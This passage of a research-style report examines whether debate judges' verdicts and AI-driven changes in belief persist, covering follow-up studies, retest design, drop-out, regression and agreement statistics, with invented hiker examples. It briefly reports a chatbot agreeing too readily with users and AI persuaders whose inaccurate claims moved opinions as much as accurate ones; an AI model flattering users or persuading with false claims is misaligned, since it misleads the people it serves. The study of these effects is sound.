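| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Most of the revisions lowered the chatbot's ratings. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and a colleague replied that the policy no longer existed. A rating collected at the end of the conversation could not have reflected that. Another participant, however, raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject.

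These results are weaker than they look. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and with five independent ratings, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a fifth of the time. Clarity fell in all 29 cases where it changed, but the fall was not significant, which suggests that a few people accounted for most of the changes. An email on the same topic is also poor evidence that anyone had acted on the advice, especially as 69 per cent of the conversations were about homework.

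Being surveyed may have changed the participants too. One said the repeated questions had made them notice how readily the chatbot agreed with them. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the effect of the surveys from the effect of using the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also cannot tell whether people judged better the second time or showed hindsight bias, the tendency to feel after an event that one knew the outcome all along.

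Still, the study gives some reason to doubt verdicts collected immediately after a debate, when judges have heard the arguments but haven't yet seen how the answer works out. It also suggests retesting judges once they have that experience, rather than on a fixed date. For example, a developer could ask the hiker again after the next winter trip, when the hiker has seen some warnings.

### Beliefs and opinions, months later

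Larger studies have followed people for months after an AI system argued with them, but these people heard only one side, as in consultancy.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then spent three rounds, or about eight minutes, answering that evidence. In the first of two experiments, belief on a scale from 0 to 100 fell by 16.8 points more than among people who had discussed something neutral. The researchers asked again ten days and two months later and found no significant change since the conversation. The confidence interval for the change over two months ran from about −2 to 2 points, so the effect could have faded only slightly. Belief in 15 widespread conspiracy theories had fallen by only about 3 points right after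 the conversation.

Changes in opinion about policy have faded faster. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI systems with champion debaters, have since followed up 2,782 of the participants in that comparison, half of them after ten months or more. The table shows the effects of the same conversations at first and at follow-up, next to those from the conspiracy study.

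| What people changed | Delay | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory, after talking to an AI system | 2 months | 16.8 points | No significant change |
| Opinion on a UK policy, after talking to an AI system | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Opinion on a UK policy, after talking to a person | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

About 14 per cent of the AI systems' effect on opinions remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI systems' lead over the humans shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers detected no effect from either kind of persuader when they gave participants in the fundraising experiment a new chance to donate about four and a half months later.

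The longer delay cannot fully explain the difference, since opinions on policy had lost more than half of their shift after one month, while conspiracy beliefs had lost almost none after two. Perhaps a believer who learns that a favourite piece of evidence is false cannot easily restore it, whereas someone with a new opinion about a policy keeps hearing arguments against it. This is a guess, as the studies differed in many other ways. If it is right, debate will have more lasting effects on questions of fact than on questions of value.

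The gains from a debate might also last longer than those from a one-sided conversation, because the judge has already heard the other side's best arguments and is less likely to be surprised by them later. No one has tested this with AI debates.

A lasting change in opinion is not necessarily an improvement. In the policy experiments, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as much as accurate ones, so some of the change that remained after ten months may rest on false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues had thought the AI systems' effect might fade faster than the humans', because long, rapid messages leave people less time to think of objections. It did not fade faster, so a developer cannot rely on time to remove the effects of hasty persuasion and leave those of good reasons.

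### Lasting habits and skills

People can also keep a habit or a skill after they have forgotten the arguments. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public before and after the participants discuss an issue at length. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, from Stanford University's CDDRL research centre, summarises a follow-up of a three-day event held in the United States in 2019. The event had large effects on turnout and voting nearly a year later, and the people most affected had come to follow politics more closely. This is encouraging about deliberation, but someone can keep following politics and still abandon the opinions they formed at the event. Three days of discussion is also much longer than the few minutes it takes to read a debate.

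*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people for two weeks after an AI system had led some of them through a reflective conversation. The conversation raised their intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that they might be wrong, by 0.187 points relative to a comparison group, and the difference was the same two weeks later. The margin of error is wide enough that about half of the effect could have faded. If the result holds up, a similar conversation might make judges more open to correction, but the retest did not measure whether people judged anything more accurately.

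The longest-lasting benefit comes from forecasting training, which still helped people a year or two later. Forecasters face new questions each time, so they cannot do well by remembering old answers. This makes forecasting a good model for training debate judges. An experimenter could train one group of judges to check quotations and notice unanswered objections, leave another untrained, and give both groups new debates a year later.

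### A retest for debate

An experimenter who wants to know whether judges keep what they gain needs at least two groups, assigned at random. One reads a debate, and the other answers the same question on the same dates without one. Suppose these are the shares of people who choose the right answer:

| Invented example | Before | Right after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 40% | 60% | 52% |
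| Asked again, no debate | 40% | 42% | 44% |

If D and C stand for the scores of the debate and comparison groups, and 0 marks the first answer, the net gain at time t is

$$G_t=(D_t-D_0)-(C_t-C_0)$$

Right after the debate, the net gain is 20 − 2 = 18 percentage points. A month later it is 12 − 4 = 8 points, so 44 per cent of the gain remains. An experimenter with no comparison group would have reported that 12 of the 20 points, or 60 per cent, had lasted. That figure includes improvement that people made without the debate, perhaps because the question made them curious enough to look up the answer.

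A third group could read the same facts as a plain list. If it also scored 52 per cent after a month, the facts alone would explain the lasting gain. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) give some reason to expect this. In *Just the Facts*, they varied the conspiracy conversations one feature at a time. The effect survived when they presented the exchange as a debate with the AI system, and when they replaced it with a single message. It shrank substantially only when they told the system to persuade people without evidence or arguments. However, they measured belief straight after the exchange, and different features might matter a month later.

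The experimenter should also ask each judge twice at the retest, first without help and then after a one-sentence reminder of the decisive fact. A judge who returns to their earlier verdict after the reminder had probably forgotten the reason for it. A judge who remembers the reason but no longer finds it convincing has changed their mind, which is a more serious problem for the developer.

A bonus for a correct verdict, like the one Liu and colleagues paid, encourages judges to try, but judges also learn which answer was right from whether they receive it. In a retest, the experimenter would have to hold back all bonuses until everyone had answered for the last time.

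### Regression, drop-out, memory and sample size

Some of a group's improvement may be regression to the mean, the tendency of people with unusually high or low scores to score closer to the average next time. Costello and colleagues kept only people who rated their belief in the conspiracy theory at 50 or more. Someone whose rating varies between 45 and 55 from day to day would enter the study only if tested on a high day, so their next rating would tend to be lower whatever the AI system told them. In the 2026 study, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points after one about an unrelated topic. Regression and any other effects common to both groups therefore explain about a tenth of the fall.

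Debate experiments can have the same problem when judges start below 50 per cent, as the invented groups above do, because guessing alone would raise their scores. Regression could also mislead a developer looking for superjudges. If 1,000 people each judged 20 debates by tossing a coin, about 58 of them would get at least 14 right. They would look like the most talented judges in the group, but would average only ten right on the next 20 debates.

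Drop-out can distort a retest even when the groups begin alike, because the people who return may differ from those who don't. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an experiment on correcting misconceptions, 11 per cent of people who had discussed their misconceptions with an AI system had dropped out after two months, compared with 20 per cent of those who had discussed something neutral with it and 8 per cent of those who had read a textbook. The people who left had held their misconceptions about as strongly at the start as those who stayed. This is reassuring, but people who had changed their minds may still have been keener to come back.

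An experimenter can check how much dropouts could change the result by making a pessimistic assumption about them. In 2024, Costello and colleagues assumed that everyone who dropped out had returned to their original belief, and still found that belief fell by 12.7 points. Suppose a fifth of each group in the invented example fails to return, and 40 per cent of those missing would be right, the same share as at the start. The debate group's score becomes 49.6 per cent and the comparison group's 43.2 per cent, so the net gain falls from 8 points to 6.4.

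Memory causes a different error. A judge who remembers choosing Alaska may choose it again to seem consistent, and the retest would then measure consistency instead of current belief. Rewording the question or asking an equivalent one that depends on the same fact helps. The experimenter could also have some people read the debate but give their first answer a month later. If they are right less often than people who gave a verdict on the same day, then giving a verdict helps people remember it.

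Because the gain fades, a retest needs many more people than a single-session experiment. An experimenter needs about 120 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 18-point difference right after the debate. Detecting the 8-point difference a month later takes about 610 per group, or about 760 at the start if a fifth will drop out. Even then, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 2 to 14 points, so the experimenter could say that some of the gain remained but not whether it was an eighth or three quarters. With groups of about 90, like the main debate group in Carro and colleagues' experiment, the interval would run from −6 to 22 points, and the experimenter would learn almost nothing from the retest.

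### Stability on questions of value

When a question has no known answer, an experimenter can still measure how often people repeat their answers, but a simple count can mislead. Suppose 200 hikers say directly whether they want an assistant to warn them about dangerous trips, and another 200 answer the same question after a debate. A month later, both groups answer again.

| Invented example | Want a warning, both times | Same answer twice | Agreement expected by chance | Agreement beyond chance (κ) |
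|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 50% | 75% | 50% | 0.50 |
| After debate | 90% | 85% | 82% | 0.17 |

The debate seems to have made answers more stable, since 85 per cent of hikers repeated theirs instead of 75 per cent. But if 90 per cent of people choose the warning each time, even two unrelated sets of answers will match 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, of the time. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

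$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A score of 1 means everyone repeated their answer, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. By this measure, the hikers who answered directly were much more consistent. Of the 20 hikers who wanted no warning after the debate, only five still wanted none a month later. The debate made the majority larger without giving a better idea of which hikers belonged to it. That may be good enough for a developer who has to set one rule for everyone, but not for one who wants to suit each user.

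A delay also makes it easier to retest the same people. Few hikers will remember a debate well after a month, so the experimenter can give them a new one with the speaking order reversed. If a hiker sides with the last speaker both times, the verdicts are better evidence of an order effect than of the hiker's preferences. If the hiker reaches the same verdict after hearing different arguments from different debaters, that is stronger evidence of a preference than giving the same answer when asked the same question again.

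A stable answer may still be mistaken. Conspiracy believers who talked about something neutral held almost the same beliefs afterwards, but that stability didn't make their beliefs well considered. A debate can also leave people with a lasting mistake. If both debaters wrongly assume that helicopters cannot reach the ridge, the hiker may want the warning for years because of it. A retest on a question of value should therefore include a few questions about the facts behind the answer, correct anything the person has got wrong, and check whether the answer changes, which would show that it depended on the mistake.

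People can also have good reasons for changing an answer. A hiker who asked for warnings in November may have received ten by March, nine of them about dangers any experienced climber knows. If the hiker then asks for the warnings to stop, the new answer is probably better informed, because nobody could have known in November how the warnings would feel. A simple stability score would still count the change as a failure of the original verdict.

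The developer can check whether an answer changed because the hiker learned something by asking for a prediction along with the first verdict. Suppose the hiker expects five warnings in ten to be useful and later reports that one was. The hiker has learned something, and the written prediction makes it harder for them to claim they knew it all along. If the prediction was about right and the answer changed anyway, something else caused the change. For example, the hiker may have forgotten the helicopters or may now care less about safety.

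Using an assistant for a long time can also influence a person's answer. To measure this, the developer could randomly assign hikers to an assistant that warns them or one that does not, then ask both groups a year later which they prefer. If each group prefers the version it has been using, their answers may mostly reflect habit, even if they are stable.
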